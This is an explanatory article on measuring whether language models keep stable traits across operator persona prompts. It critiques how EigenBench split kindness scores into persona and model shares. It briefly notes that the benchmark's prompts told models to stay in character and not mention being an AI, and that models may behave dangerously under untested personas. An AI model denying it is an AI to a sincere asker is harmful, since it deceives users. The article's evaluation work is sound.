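# Do language models keep stable dispositions across system prompts? Splitting judge scores between model and persona

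## The question and the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Its behaviour depends on its developer's training and on the text in front of it when it writes. Some of that text usually comes from neither the developer nor the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word *operator* for a company or person who builds a product on such a model. Operators mostly instruct the model through a *system prompt*, which comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave. In the document's example, an airline might tell its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, so that nobody mistakes the assistant's remarks for official advice about delays. An operator can also give the model a persona.

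Suppose the operator now replaces that system prompt with another, and the cheerful helper becomes a curt specialist. Do the answers still show anything characteristic of the model, or would any other model have written much the same thing under the same instructions?

Researchers have tried to answer this question by giving several models the same set of personas, having judges score the answers, and estimating how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the persona. The best-known attempt, *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), started from the hypothesis that language models have tendencies that persist across prompts. It tested five models with the same five personas, attributed 79% of the variation to the persona and 21% to the model, and interpreted the 21% as support for the hypothesis. *Stable Personas* (2026) makes a similar split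 for models that simulate people, with the wording of the prompt as an extra factor, and *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) does so for simulations in which different models write posts side by side. To interpret these percentages, readers need to know what total they are a share of and what "persist" means.

### Two models, two personas, one trait

Here, *model* means the trained language model apart from any prompt. Training fixes a very large set of numbers in the model, and a prompt doesn't change them, so in a trivial sense the model stays the same across prompts. The open question is whether its behaviour does too. A *persona prompt* is a system prompt, or part of one, that assigns the model a character, role or outlook. For instance, Chang and colleagues tell a model in one of their prompts to be a harmonious assistant who follows Taoist principles.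 The airline's rule about the weather is also a system prompt, but it doesn't assign a persona.

In an invented example, two models, A and B, each answer the same hundred user messages twice, once with the persona of a patient teacher and once with that of a blunt critic. A *judge* is a language model or a person that scores or compares answers against stated criteria. Here, the judge reads every answer without knowing who wrote it and marks its kindness from 0 to 10. Averaging the hundred marks for each combination of model and persona gives four scores.

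| | Patient teacher | Blunt critic | Mean for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean for the persona | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Each combination of a model and a persona is a *cell*, so this table has four cells (8, 4, 6 and 2). Chang and colleagues call this combination a "model". The design is *crossed* because every model receives every persona.

The question can be answered only if models and personas are crossed. If A had played only the teacher and B only the critic, the scores would be 8 and 2, and nobody could tell how much of the six-point gap came from the models and how much from the personas. When both models play both personas, one can hold the persona fixed and see that A scores two points higher than B, then hold the model fixed and see that the teacher scores four points higher than the critic.

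Leaving out the persona doesn't quite reveal the "real" model. In EigenBench, a model with an empty persona still has its default system prompt. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) make a more general point in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They varied the writing task (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script), not the persona, and they argue that a bare question with no such task is also a context, with its own effects on the answers. A neutral condition is useful to include in the table, but it doesn't show what the model is like underneath any better than the other conditions do.

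### What a share of variance is

The *mean* is the ordinary average, which is 5 for these four scores. The *variance* measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The scores lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from it, so the squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is their average, 5. (The mean and variance are equal here only by coincidence.) Squaring stops distances above and below the mean from cancelling out, and it makes it possible to split the variance into parts that add up to the total.

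To find the model's piece of the variance, we replace each score with its model's mean across the two personas. The scores become 6 and 6 for A and 4 and 4 for B. Each is one point from the overall mean, so the variance is 1. To find the persona's piece, we replace each score with its persona's mean across the two models. Both teacher scores become 7 and both critic scores become 3. Each is two points from the overall mean, so the variance is 4. The two pieces add up to the original variance of 5. The *share of variance* is each piece divided by the total, or 20% for the model and 80% for the persona.

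Real scores are rarely just the sum of a model effect and a persona effect. Models respond differently to the same persona, which leaves a remainder called the interaction. A second round of scoring also never reproduces the first exactly.

The 20% is a share of the variance in scores. It describes differences between scores, not the fraction of each answer that comes from the model rather than the prompt. A trait that all the models have in common produces no such differences. If training had made A and B exactly equally kind, the model's share would be zero, however kind they were and however consistently they stayed that way.

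### Three things "persists" can mean

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century on the same problem with people. Someone friendly at a party may be cold at work, so in what sense does that person have a friendly disposition? *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) sorts through the answers, and its distinctions also apply here if models replace people and personas replace situations.

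"Stable" can mean that the *level* stays the same, so that a model that scores 6 for kindness as a teacher also scores 6 as a critic and in any other role. Expecting this in general is close to absurd, because a persona prompt tells the model to act as somebody else and, as Trhlik and colleagues remark, its answers should be expected to shift. But a developer may want a constant level for particular behaviours. Askell and colleagues write that Claude should by default never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks, whatever the operator has instructed and even while it plays a persona with another name. A model fails that standard if it breaks it under even one persona.

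A weaker meaning is that the *ranking* of the models stays the same while all the scores move. Here are three invented models under three personas:

| | Patient teacher | Plain assistant | Blunt critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Model B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Model C | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A is kinder than B and B is kinder than C in every column, so the ranking persists. The level doesn't, because each model loses six points from teacher to critic. C as the teacher is even kinder than A as the plain assistant. "A is the kindest model" is therefore true only when the models are compared under the same prompt. An operator who overlooks this could pick A, write a harsh system prompt, and end up with a less kind product than a competitor who chose C. If every model kept its level exactly, the ranking couldn't change either.

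For a long time, psychologists took consistency to mean a stable ranking. Mischel and Shoda describe decades of attempts to show that people keep their places relative to one another from one situation to the next. The results were discouraging from the start, with correlations that were typically above zero but low. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) applied this idea, which psychologists call rank-order stability, to language models. They asked, "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" Jack and Jane are characters played by a single model, and the situations are conversations about topics such as chess, grammar and jokes. To study models under different personas, one has to rank the models instead of the characters and treat the personas as the situations.

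A model can have a higher average score than another without ranking above it under every persona. Suppose one model scores 9 as the teacher and 3 as the critic, for an average of 6, and another scores 5 and 4, for an average of 4.5. The first model has the higher average but scores lower as the critic. Mischel and Shoda compare averages of this kind to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it isn't enough to predict the weather there on a particular day.

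The remaining meaning is that a model has a characteristic *pattern* of responses to different personas. Consider two more invented models:

| | Patient teacher | Blunt critic | Mean for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Model E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

D and E have identical means, so the model's share of the variance is zero, and their ranking reverses from one column to the other. Anyone who had worked with both could still easily tell them apart, because D's behavior changes greatly with the role it is given and E's barely changes. If the same difference appears next week with new questions, it is a regularity in how each model behaves, and it supports predictions. A split of the variance counts this difference as interaction, so a reader who looks only at the model's share will miss it.

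Mischel and Shoda call such regularities "if... then..." patterns and treat them as part of personality. Their evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour in five kinds of situation, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The researchers compared each child's behaviour with what was normal in that situation, to separate what was peculiar to the child from the effect of the situation. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. The researchers then drew up a second profile of each child from a separate set of occasions. This child's two profiles correlated at 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. Another child's correlated at 0.49, so these patterns,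 like rankings, can be more or less stable.

That second set of occasions is essential because, with one score per cell, we can't tell whether D's swing from 8 to 2 is a lasting habit or a fluke of the questions and the marking.

With several traits, one can also ask whether a model keeps the same order among its values. Kovač and colleagues call this ipsative stability and illustrate it with Jack again: "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Benevolence?" A test that scores only kindness can't measure this. The distinction between order and level also applies here. A model might prefer outcome X to outcome Y in every context but vary in how much of Y it would need to make up for losing X, so Trhlik and colleagues measure the preference order and this trade-off separately.

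### Who needs which answer

The people who train, deploy and evaluate models need different kinds of persistence. Under Anthropic's constitution, a model's character and values should stay fundamentally stable while its tone adapts to the setting. Its trainers therefore need to know whether what they trained in survives an operator's prompt, and for a trait like honesty about being an AI, the level itself must stay constant. An operator who has already written a persona and is choosing between two models needs less. If rankings hold across prompts, a comparison published under a different prompt is an adequate guide, but if models have strong patterns of their own, the operator needs to test both with the actual prompt. Evaluators are probably in the hardest position. Kovač and colleagues warn that tests with minimal context may reveal little about how a model behaves in deployment, where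 many contexts are unforeseen, and Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a safety guarantee obtained under one framing gives limited assurance in another. A stable ranking would not solve this problem, since the safest of five models can still do something dangerous under an untested persona. Not everybody wants persistence, either. Kovač and colleagues note that a researcher who uses a model to simulate a varied population needs its values to change with the persona, while a developer worried about misuse may want them to stay the same even when the prompt asks for a change.

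## How EigenBench split 25 scores into 79% and 21%

Chang and colleagues built EigenBench to measure how well language models live up to a stated set of values, such as kindness. Nobody has an answer key for these values, so the models judge one another. The persona experiment is a side application that takes up a short passage of the paper. The 21% comes from a long chain of steps, several of which affect how the figure can be interpreted.

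There is good reason to score models on what they write, as EigenBench does, rather than on how they rate themselves. In the paper, eight models also rated themselves from 1 to 7 on the criteria for kindness. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score of the eight, but EigenBench ranked Claude third and Grok sixth.

### The 25 cells and their instructions

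The five models were Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT 4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Grok 4 from xAI and DeepSeek v3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All five date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. The personas were neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate. The neutral persona has no text, and the researchers had another OpenAI model write a short paragraph for each of the others.

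Pairing every model with every persona gives 25 combinations. Each combination answered questions and judged answers, with the same persona prompt in place for both tasks.

The questions came from r/AskReddit, a forum where people put open questions to strangers. Examples include what the purpose of life is, how you would pass the time as a prisoner of war, and what would happen if you and 7.7 billion clones of yourself ran the world. The answering cell received only the question and its system prompt, not the judges' criteria.

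After the persona text, the system prompt in every cell included the same two sentences, which appear only in the appendix. They instructed the model to "Respond in character to the following scenario" and not to mention being an AI. In the neutral cells, where the persona text was empty, these two sentences were the whole system prompt.

The "neutral" condition in this experiment therefore differs from ordinary use of the assistant. The model had to play a character but was given no description of one, so it had to make one up or find a way around the instruction. In an ordinary chat, nobody has told the model to act, and it is free to call itself an AI when a person asks about the purpose of life.

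The slides from Chang and colleagues' conference talk give examples of such answers to the question of how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 answers as a wisecracking old-timer who calls the reader "kid" and predicts that humans will "trip over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse". Grok 4 writes that it has thought about this "while gazing at the stars (or at least imagining I am)". The slide names the models but gives no persona for either. Claude 4 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred Grok's answer and objected to the "cynical mockery" in DeepSeek's.

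If DeepSeek wrote that with an empty persona, its loss shows what sort of character DeepSeek invents when it has to. That may well be stable, but it is different from how kindly DeepSeek treats somebody who comes to it with a problem, which an operator would usually care about more.

The two sentences could raise or lower the 21%. An order to stay in character could make all the models follow their personas more closely, which would shrink the differences between models. In the neutral column, it could widen those differences, because five models with no character to play may each invent a quite different one. Rerunning the 25 cells without the two sentences would settle this with fairly little work. The instruction also hides openness about being an AI, a trait that a developer might particularly want to persist.

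### Reflections and verdicts

The judges used a list of criteria that Chang and colleagues call a constitution. (They use the word for any document that describes a set of values, not just Anthropic's.) This experiment used the "Universal Kindness" constitution, which has eight criteria. One favours the answer that shows compassion, generosity and goodwill, another favours "actual caring rather than performative concern", and a third concerns effects beyond the immediate conversation.

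A judge first read the question, the constitution and one answer, then wrote a reflection on how well the answer fitted the constitution. It did the same for a second answer. Then it received both answers with both reflections and gave a verdict of 1 if the first answer fitted better, 2 if the second did, or 0 for a tie. The judge wasn't told which cells had produced the answers. A judge can also give a separate verdict for each of the eight criteria, which turns one comparison into eight data points. Because these verdicts concern the same two answers, they will tend to agree and so hold less information than verdicts on eight different pairs.

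Judges write reflections because those that skip them often choose without analysing each answer. EigenBench tested this on five smaller models, measuring how strongly each judge favoured an answer for coming first or second and how often its preferences were circular (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X). With reflections, GPT 4.1 Nano's bias towards the first answer fell from 0.42 to 0.24, and its rate of circular preferences fell from 0.15 to 0.05. Claude 3 Haiku's bias towards the second answer fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Most of the other measures also improved, though a few got slightly worse.

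The reflections help, but a good deal of order bias remains, so EigenBench collected every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the judge chose the same *position* both times, it had contradicted itself, and EigenBench recorded a tie. If it chose the same *answer* both times, the preference stood. If it declared a tie in one order and a preference in the other, EigenBench kept both verdicts unchanged.

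### From verdicts to strengths

With 25 cells, each question has 300 pairs of answers and 25 possible judges for each pair, or 7,500 combinations. Covering them all over many questions would be very expensive, so EigenBench divided the answers to each question into groups and had one randomly chosen judge compare the answers within each group. It then fitted a statistical model to these verdicts to estimate the rest.

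This model is an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from wins and losses. Every player has a positive number called a strength, and the chance that a player wins is that player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The statistician Roger Davidson added ties in 1970. EigenBench goes one step further and lets the strength depend on who is judging, since two judges may reasonably disagree about which answer is kinder. Write $s_{ij}$ for the strength of cell $j$ in the eyes of judge $i$. When judge $i$ compares cells $j$ and $k$, the probabilities are

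$$P(j \text{ wins})=\frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ij}+s_{ik}+\lambda_i\sqrt{s_{ij}s_{ik}}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\lambda_i\sqrt{s_{ij}s_{ik}}}{s_{ij}+s_{ik}+\lambda_i\sqrt{s_{ij}s_{ik}}}$$

A judge with a higher tie propensity, $\lambda_i$, declares more ties. Suppose a judge with $\lambda_i = 1$ compares a cell of strength 4 with a cell of strength 1. The square root of 4 × 1 is 2, so the denominator is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The stronger cell wins with probability 4/7, the weaker one wins with probability 1/7, and the judge declares a tie with probability 2/7.

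The strengths themselves come from two lists of numbers:

$$s_{ij}=\exp(u_i\cdot v_j)$$

Here the list $v_j$ describes the cell that answers, and the list $u_i$ describes the judge. EigenBench calls the first a *model disposition* and the second a *judge lens*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the first entry of $v_j$ stood for warmth and the second for concern about third parties. A judge whose lens has a large first entry and a small second one would then give high strengths to warm answers and little weight to concern about third parties. In practice the entries have no labels. The fitting program starts from small random numbers and adjusts all the lenses, dispositions and tie propensities until the judges' actual verdicts become as probable as possible.

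Each of the 25 cells has its own "model disposition" $v_j$, which describes a model *with* a persona. GPT 4.1 with the taoist prompt and GPT 4.1 with the corporate prompt therefore have separate dispositions, and the fit does not use the fact that the same model wrote both sets of answers. This is a strength of the design, because any resemblance among GPT 4.1's five cells comes from the verdicts, not from an assumption built into the fit. But a fitted $v_j$ by itself is no evidence that anything about the model persists when the persona changes.

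EigenBench also tested lists of 1 to 30 entries. Longer lists predicted verdicts better up to about 20 entries, but the paper calls the total gain over a single entry "surprisingly small". A single scale therefore captures most of what the judges' verdicts reveal about the 25 cells.

### From strengths to a consensus

At this point each judge has its own strengths for all the cells. To combine them, Chang and colleagues first turned each judge's strengths into shares that add up to 1:

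$$T_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}+\tfrac12\lambda_i\sum_{k\neq j}\sqrt{s_{ij}s_{ik}}}{\sum_{l}\left(s_{il}+\tfrac12\lambda_i\sum_{k\neq l}\sqrt{s_{il}s_{ik}}\right)}$$

$T_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $i$ would choose cell $j$'s answer if it read all the answers to a question and picked the best, tossing a coin if two tied for first place. With only the two cells from the example above, the stronger one gets its 4/7 plus half of the tie probability, for a total of 5/7, and the weaker one gets the remaining 2/7.

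Each row of the *trust matrix* $T$, which has 25 rows and 25 columns here, holds one judge's shares. EigenBench averages these rows, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves, on the premise that "kinder models are also better judges of kindness", as the researchers put it on their slides. Google's PageRank similarly gives more weight to links from important web pages. EigenBench takes its procedure from EigenTrust, a 2003 method for rating the reputation of computers in a file-sharing network.

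The final scores therefore have to satisfy a circular condition. Each cell's score is the average of what the judges give it, weighted by the judges' own scores:

$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,T_{ij},\qquad\text{or for all cells at once}\qquad t=tT$$

If multiplying a list of numbers $t$ by the matrix leaves it unchanged, $t$ is an *eigenvector* of the matrix, which is where EigenBench gets its name. In an invented example with two judges, A picks its own answer as best 60% of the time, and B picks its own 80% of the time.

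| | Share given to A | Share given to B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A and B start with equal weights of 0.5. A's new score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for B. These scores become the new weights, so B's judgments count for more in the next round. A then gets 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 and B gets 0.64. The round after that gives 0.344 and 0.656, and the changes keep getting smaller.

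The scores settle at 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. As a check, A's score is 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 1/3. B would have scored 0.6 with equal voting, and the weighting raises that to 0.67.

EigenBench illustrates the result with judges who take turns in a chair. Whoever is in the chair chooses the cell with the best answer to a random question to go next. In the long run, $t_j$ is the fraction of the time that cell $j$ spends in the chair.

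B wins here because A prefers B's answer 40% of the time, while B prefers A's only 20% of the time. No outside judge has confirmed that B is kinder, and B might just prefer its own style more strongly than A does. With 25 cells, any one judge's opinion of itself counts for much less, but the method still treats agreement among judges as correctness. ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard that grew out of EigenBench, acknowledges that the weighting can reduce the influence of an eccentric judge but can't correct a preference the whole pool shares.

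The premise about kind judges is also open to doubt, because having a trait is different from being able to recognise it. *Notes on EigenBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, uses compliance as an example. A judge that is far too eager to please might rate every answer highly on the trait, while a sophisticated judge with a normal level of compliance could easily spot the excess.

Chang and colleagues ran a related test, using the same procedure on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions have correct answers, but the judges didn't see them. EigenBench ranked 15 models purely from their opinions of one another's choices. Its ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one, out of a possible 105, and only about one random ordering in 200,000 comes that close. This shows that the method can recover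 a real ranking from models' judgements of one another. It is weaker evidence that the method works for kindness, because knowing the answer to a physics question and recognising it are nearly the same skill, whereas a model that writes blunt prose may still be a good judge of warmth.

### Trust scores and Elo ratings

The 25 numbers in $t$ are the *trust scores*. They add up to 1, so the average cell has 0.04, and one cell can rise only if others fall. For publication EigenBench usually converts them to Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use:

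$$\text{Elo}_j=1500+400\log_{10}(N\,t_j)$$

$N$ is the number of cells, so a cell with an average trust score gets 1500, and doubling a trust score adds about 120 points. In a separate run with the same five models and no personas, also on r/AskReddit questions and Universal Kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1567 and DeepSeek v3 came last with 1419. Their trust scores were about 0.29 and 0.13, where the average is 0.2.

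A rating of 1500 is the average for the current population, so ratings can shift when the population changes. EigenBench measured this shift by adding Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku to a group of four models, holding the average of the original four fixed. Three of the four moved by 11 points or less, while Grok 4 dropped from 1501 to 1478. ValueArena instead includes the same three reference models in every run and sets their average to 1500.

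Chang and colleagues calculated the split between model and persona from the trust scores, not the Elo ratings. The same verdicts could give a different percentage on the Elo scale. For example, three cells with trust scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 are evenly spaced in Elo, 120 points apart. In trust scores, the second gap is twice the first, and because variance squares the distances, the top cell counts for much more.

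### The result and how its authors read it

EigenBench calculated a split of 79% for the persona and 21% for the model from the 25 trust scores, and interpreted the 21% as a sign of lasting dispositions.

Chang and colleagues have presented the split differently over time. The abstract of the paper's first version called the model's part a "small residual" that "quantifies the disposition of the model itself". The abstract published at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, leaves out the split, but the slides for their oral presentation there include it, with the comment that models "show consistent dispositions" even when the prompts differ. *Notes on EigenBench* treats the same numbers mainly as a finding about personas, which outweigh the model roughly 80 to 20. The two readings are compatible, and a reader who only wants to know what to change to get kinder answers will care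 more about the 79%.

There is a fair case for EigenBench's interpretation. Every model was given every persona, so no model could score well just by being assigned the kind ones. The judges weren't told whose answers they were reading, and the fit was not given any information about which scores came from the same model. The personas could also be expected to have a strong effect, since the judges were scoring kindness and several personas ask for kindness or compassion outright. If the choice of model had made no difference, the five models' averages should have differed only by chance. A fifth of the variance, if it holds up, would be a respectable amount for the model to explain.

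The percentage doesn't fully support the word "consistent," though. A model can have a high average and still score below a rival under some personas, as in the earlier example with invented teacher and critic scores. To justify the word, one would have to compare how the five models rank under each persona.

EigenBench also gives no interval for the 21%, so one can't tell how precise it is, although the paper does calculate intervals elsewhere. It uses the *bootstrap*, which draws a new dataset at random from the verdicts already collected, with some verdicts appearing more than once and others not at all, then refits everything. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies. For the five models without personas, the paper also studies how the intervals shrink as the data grow. According to a curve fitted to those results, the 95% intervals for trust scores are 0.13 to 0.31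 wide with 125 comparisons, which is too wide to be useful when the average score is 0.2, and 0.005 to 0.013 wide with 32,000. Recomputing the 21% share in each redrawn dataset would give an interval for it too.

Even that interval would probably be too narrow. ValueArena points out that redrawing verdicts doesn't account for the chance involved in which questions were chosen. If a question happens to favor one model, it will favor that model in every redrawn dataset, and only redrawing the questions would reveal the problem.

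Chang and colleagues' own results suggest that the choice of questions affects the scores. They scored the five models without personas on two further sets of questions, one of them from Open Assistant, a collection of messages that people wrote to a chatbot. They describe the ratings as relatively consistent, with exceptions for Grok 4 and GPT 4.1, but those exceptions are large. Between r/AskReddit and Open Assistant, Grok 4 rose from 1468 to 1559, and GPT 4.1 fell from 1478 to 1403, which took it from third place to last. Claude 4 Sonnet also lost 70 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first on all three sets. Part of the change may come from the prompt, because it told the models not to mention being an AI and one of the Open Assistant questions asked them to introduce themselves. The persona experiment used only r/AskReddit questions, so it doesn't show whether the model's share would be 21%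 on another set.

The two percentages add up to 100, which leaves nothing for interaction. It would be strange if each persona changed all five models' scores by the same amount. For example, the taoist prompt might make Grok 4 much gentler and hardly change Claude. Any such differences in the 25 scores must be included in the 79% or the 21%, along with any noise. The phrase "small residual" suggests the 21%, since a residual is normally what remains after the other part is removed, but where the interaction ends up depends on the formula.

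## Computing the model, persona and interaction shares

The formula behind the 79% and 21% shares, which Chang and colleagues give in an appendix, includes the interaction in the persona's share. The arithmetic is correct, but the 79% share contains more than its label suggests, and the 21% share isn't a residual in the usual sense.

### The law of total variance

Imagine drawing one of the 25 cells at random and reading off its trust score. Call the cell's model $m$ and the score $T$ (here a single number, not the trust matrix). The *law of total variance*, a general theorem of probability, splits the spread of such a number into two parts:

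$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid m)]+\operatorname{Var}[\operatorname{E}(T\mid m)]$$

"E" means the average, and the vertical bar means "given". To get $\operatorname{Var}[\operatorname{E}(T\mid m)]$, average each model's five scores and take the variance of the five averages. This is the variance *between* models, and it measures the model main effect. To get $\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid m)]$, take the variance of each model's five scores around that model's own average, then average the five variances. This is the variance *within* models. Written out, with $\bar t_m$ for a model's average and $\bar t$ for the overall average of 0.04, the two are

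$$\operatorname{Var}[\operatorname{E}(T\mid m)]=\frac15\sum_m(\bar t_m-\bar t)^2,\qquad \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T\mid m)]=\frac15\sum_m\frac15\sum_p(t_{mp}-\bar t_m)^2$$

The appendix writes the number of models with the same symbol that the paper uses elsewhere for the total number of cells, 25. In this calculation the symbol must equal 5, or the two terms won't add up to the total.

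The between-model variance came to 21% of the total. The other 79% is variance within each model's row of scores, where only the persona changes. Chang and colleagues call it "the variance explained by the persona", but it is the sum of three parts. Some personas raise or lower every model's score, a model may respond to a persona differently from the other models, and some of the variation is noise that would be there even if the persona had no effect.

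The 21% is the model's main effect, which the formula calculates directly, although the first abstract called it a "small residual". The formula assigns the remaining 79% to the persona, so that share also includes the residual in the statistical sense, which is whatever the two main effects leave unexplained.

The 79% still has a valid interpretation. People who study how computer simulations respond to their inputs distinguish an input's main effect from its *total effect*, which also includes every interaction involving that input. Ignoring noise, 79% is the persona's total effect and 21% is the model's main effect. Both quantities are valid, but comparing them favors the persona, because the interaction involves the model and the persona equally but is counted only for the persona.

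### Splitting a table three ways

To separate the interaction, we need the persona averages as well as the model averages. Here is an invented table of kindness scores for three models and three personas:

| | Neutral | Warm | Business | Mean for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Model C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Mean for the persona | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

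*Sums of squares* are easier to work with than variances. A sum of squares adds up the squared differences without dividing by the number of cells, and leaving out that division doesn't change the shares. The nine scores differ from the overall mean of 5 by 1, 3, −1, 0, 3, −3, −1, 0 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 34, the total to split among model, persona and interaction.

The model means differ from the overall mean by 1, 0 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 2, and each mean averages three cells, so the model's sum of squares is 3 × 2 = 6. The persona means differ from the overall mean by 0, 2 and −2, so the persona's sum of squares is 3 × 8 = 24.

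That leaves 34 − 30 = 4 for the interaction, but calculating it directly shows where it comes from. If there were no interaction, each score would be the overall mean plus the model's effect plus the persona's effect. Model B is exactly average and the warm persona adds 2, so B should score 7 as the warm persona. It scores 8. Doing the same for every cell gives these differences between the actual and predicted scores:

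| | Neutral | Warm | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Model C | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Four cells are each off by one point, so the sum of squares is 4. Model A's scores change across personas exactly as the average model's do, B's change more, and C's change less.

For $a$ models and $b$ personas, with $x_{mp}$ for the score in a cell and bars for averages, the general formulas are

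$$SS_{\text{model}}=b\sum_m(\bar x_m-\bar x)^2,\qquad SS_{\text{persona}}=a\sum_p(\bar x_p-\bar x)^2$$

$$SS_{\text{interaction}}=\sum_m\sum_p(x_{mp}-\bar x_m-\bar x_p+\bar x)^2$$

The model, persona and interaction parts add up to the total because the model effects, the persona effects and the leftover differences each sum to zero, so the cross-products from squaring the whole expression cancel out. This only works if the table is complete. If model C refused to play the business persona, which has the lowest scores, its mean would rise from 4 to 4.5, and part of the persona's effect would be counted as a difference between models.

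With the full table, the model's share is 6/34 (17.6%), the persona's is 24/34 (70.6%) and the interaction's is 4/34 (11.8%). The EigenBench formula would give 17.6% for the model and 82.4% for the persona. The squared distances from each model's own mean add up to 8 for A, 18 for B and 2 for C, and their total, 28, is 82.4% of 34. Most of that total comes from B, whose scores change more than average with the persona.

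### Conditioning on the persona instead

The law of total variance works equally well with the persona in the model's place. One then calculates the variance between personas first and assigns the rest to the model. For the table above, this gives 70.6% for the persona and 29.4% for the model. Both formulas are correct and use the same scores, but the model's share is about two-thirds larger with this one.

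In an extreme case the choice decides everything:

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Mean for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Model B | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean for the persona | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four means are 5, so neither the model nor the persona has a main effect, and the entire variance is interaction. We can't predict a score in this table without knowing both the model and the persona. If we condition on the model, as EigenBench does, the variance between models is zero and the persona is credited with 100%, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that these models have no tendencies of their own. If we condition on the persona instead, the model is credited with 100%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that prompts don't matter.

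For EigenBench, conditioning on the persona would leave the persona's share at 79% or less and the model's at 21% or more. By how much depends on the size of the interaction and the noise. The choice of formula therefore didn't favour the hypothesis that models have lasting tendencies. If anything, it gave the model the smaller of the two shares that the same scores would support. (A larger share that consisted of interaction would be evidence for characteristic patterns of response, though, not for a stable ranking.)

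### Telling interaction from noise

To tell real leftover differences from accidents of the questions and the judging, one has to measure every cell at least twice.

Suppose the nine scores in the three-by-three table are averages of two runs, and the runs differ by two points in every cell. Model B as the warm persona, for instance, scored 9 in one run and 7 in the other. There are now 18 scores, so the three earlier sums of squares double to 12, 48 and 8. Each score is one point from its cell's average, so noise adds a sum of squares of 18, bringing the total to 86.

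| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 14.0% |
| Persona | 48 | 55.8% |
| Interaction | 8 | 9.3% |
| Noise | 18 | 20.9% |

Noise of this size would produce an apparent interaction even if all the models responded to personas in the same way. The estimated noise variance of a single score is 2 (a sum of squares of 18 divided by nine, because each of the nine cells has one independent difference). In a three-by-three table, only four of the leftover differences can vary freely, because every row and column must sum to zero. Chance alone should therefore contribute about 4 × 2 = 8 to the interaction sum of squares, which is the value in the table. B's exaggerated responses and C's muted ones may therefore be due to chance. If the runs had agreed to within a tenth of a point, the same value of 8 would be strong evidence of a real interaction.

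The main effects also contain noise, because averaging a few noisy scores doesn't remove all of it. Part of EigenBench's 21% must therefore be due to chance, and estimating how much requires a further calculation.

EigenBench could get its second measurement without any new answers by splitting the r/AskReddit questions into two random halves, fitting the statistical model to each half, and treating the two sets of 25 trust scores as two runs. Each half would give noisier scores than the full dataset, but the difference between the two sets would show how large the noise is. ValueArena already publishes the raw verdicts behind its runs, so anyone could do this check on a crossed run there without querying the models again.

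### Trust scores, logarithms and strengths

The shares also depend on the units of the scores. Changing the zero point makes no difference, and neither does multiplying every score by the same number. But a transformation that stretches one part of the scale more than another, such as taking logarithms, can change all three shares. Take these four scores:

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 |
|---|---|---|
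| Model A | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 6 |

The mean is 3, and the sums of squares are 9 for the model, 4 for the persona and 1 for the interaction, for a total of 14. The shares are therefore 64%, 29% and 7%. The interaction arises because the second persona adds one point to A's score and three to B's.

In relative terms, the two models respond identically to the change of persona, because the second persona doubles both scores. B scores three times as high as A under both personas. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction disappears, and the shares become 72% for model, 28% for persona and 0% for interaction.

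Dividing the four numbers by 12 makes them add up to 1, so they can be treated as trust scores. The shares stay the same. The Elo formula then gives about 1309 and 1430 for A, and 1500 and 1620 for B. The second persona adds about 120 points to each model's score, and B is about 191 points ahead of A under each persona. Elo is a logarithm of the trust score, multiplied by 400 and shifted, so it always gives the same shares as the logarithm.

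Logarithms don't always make an interaction smaller. In the three-by-three table they make it larger:

| Table | Scale | Model | Persona | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
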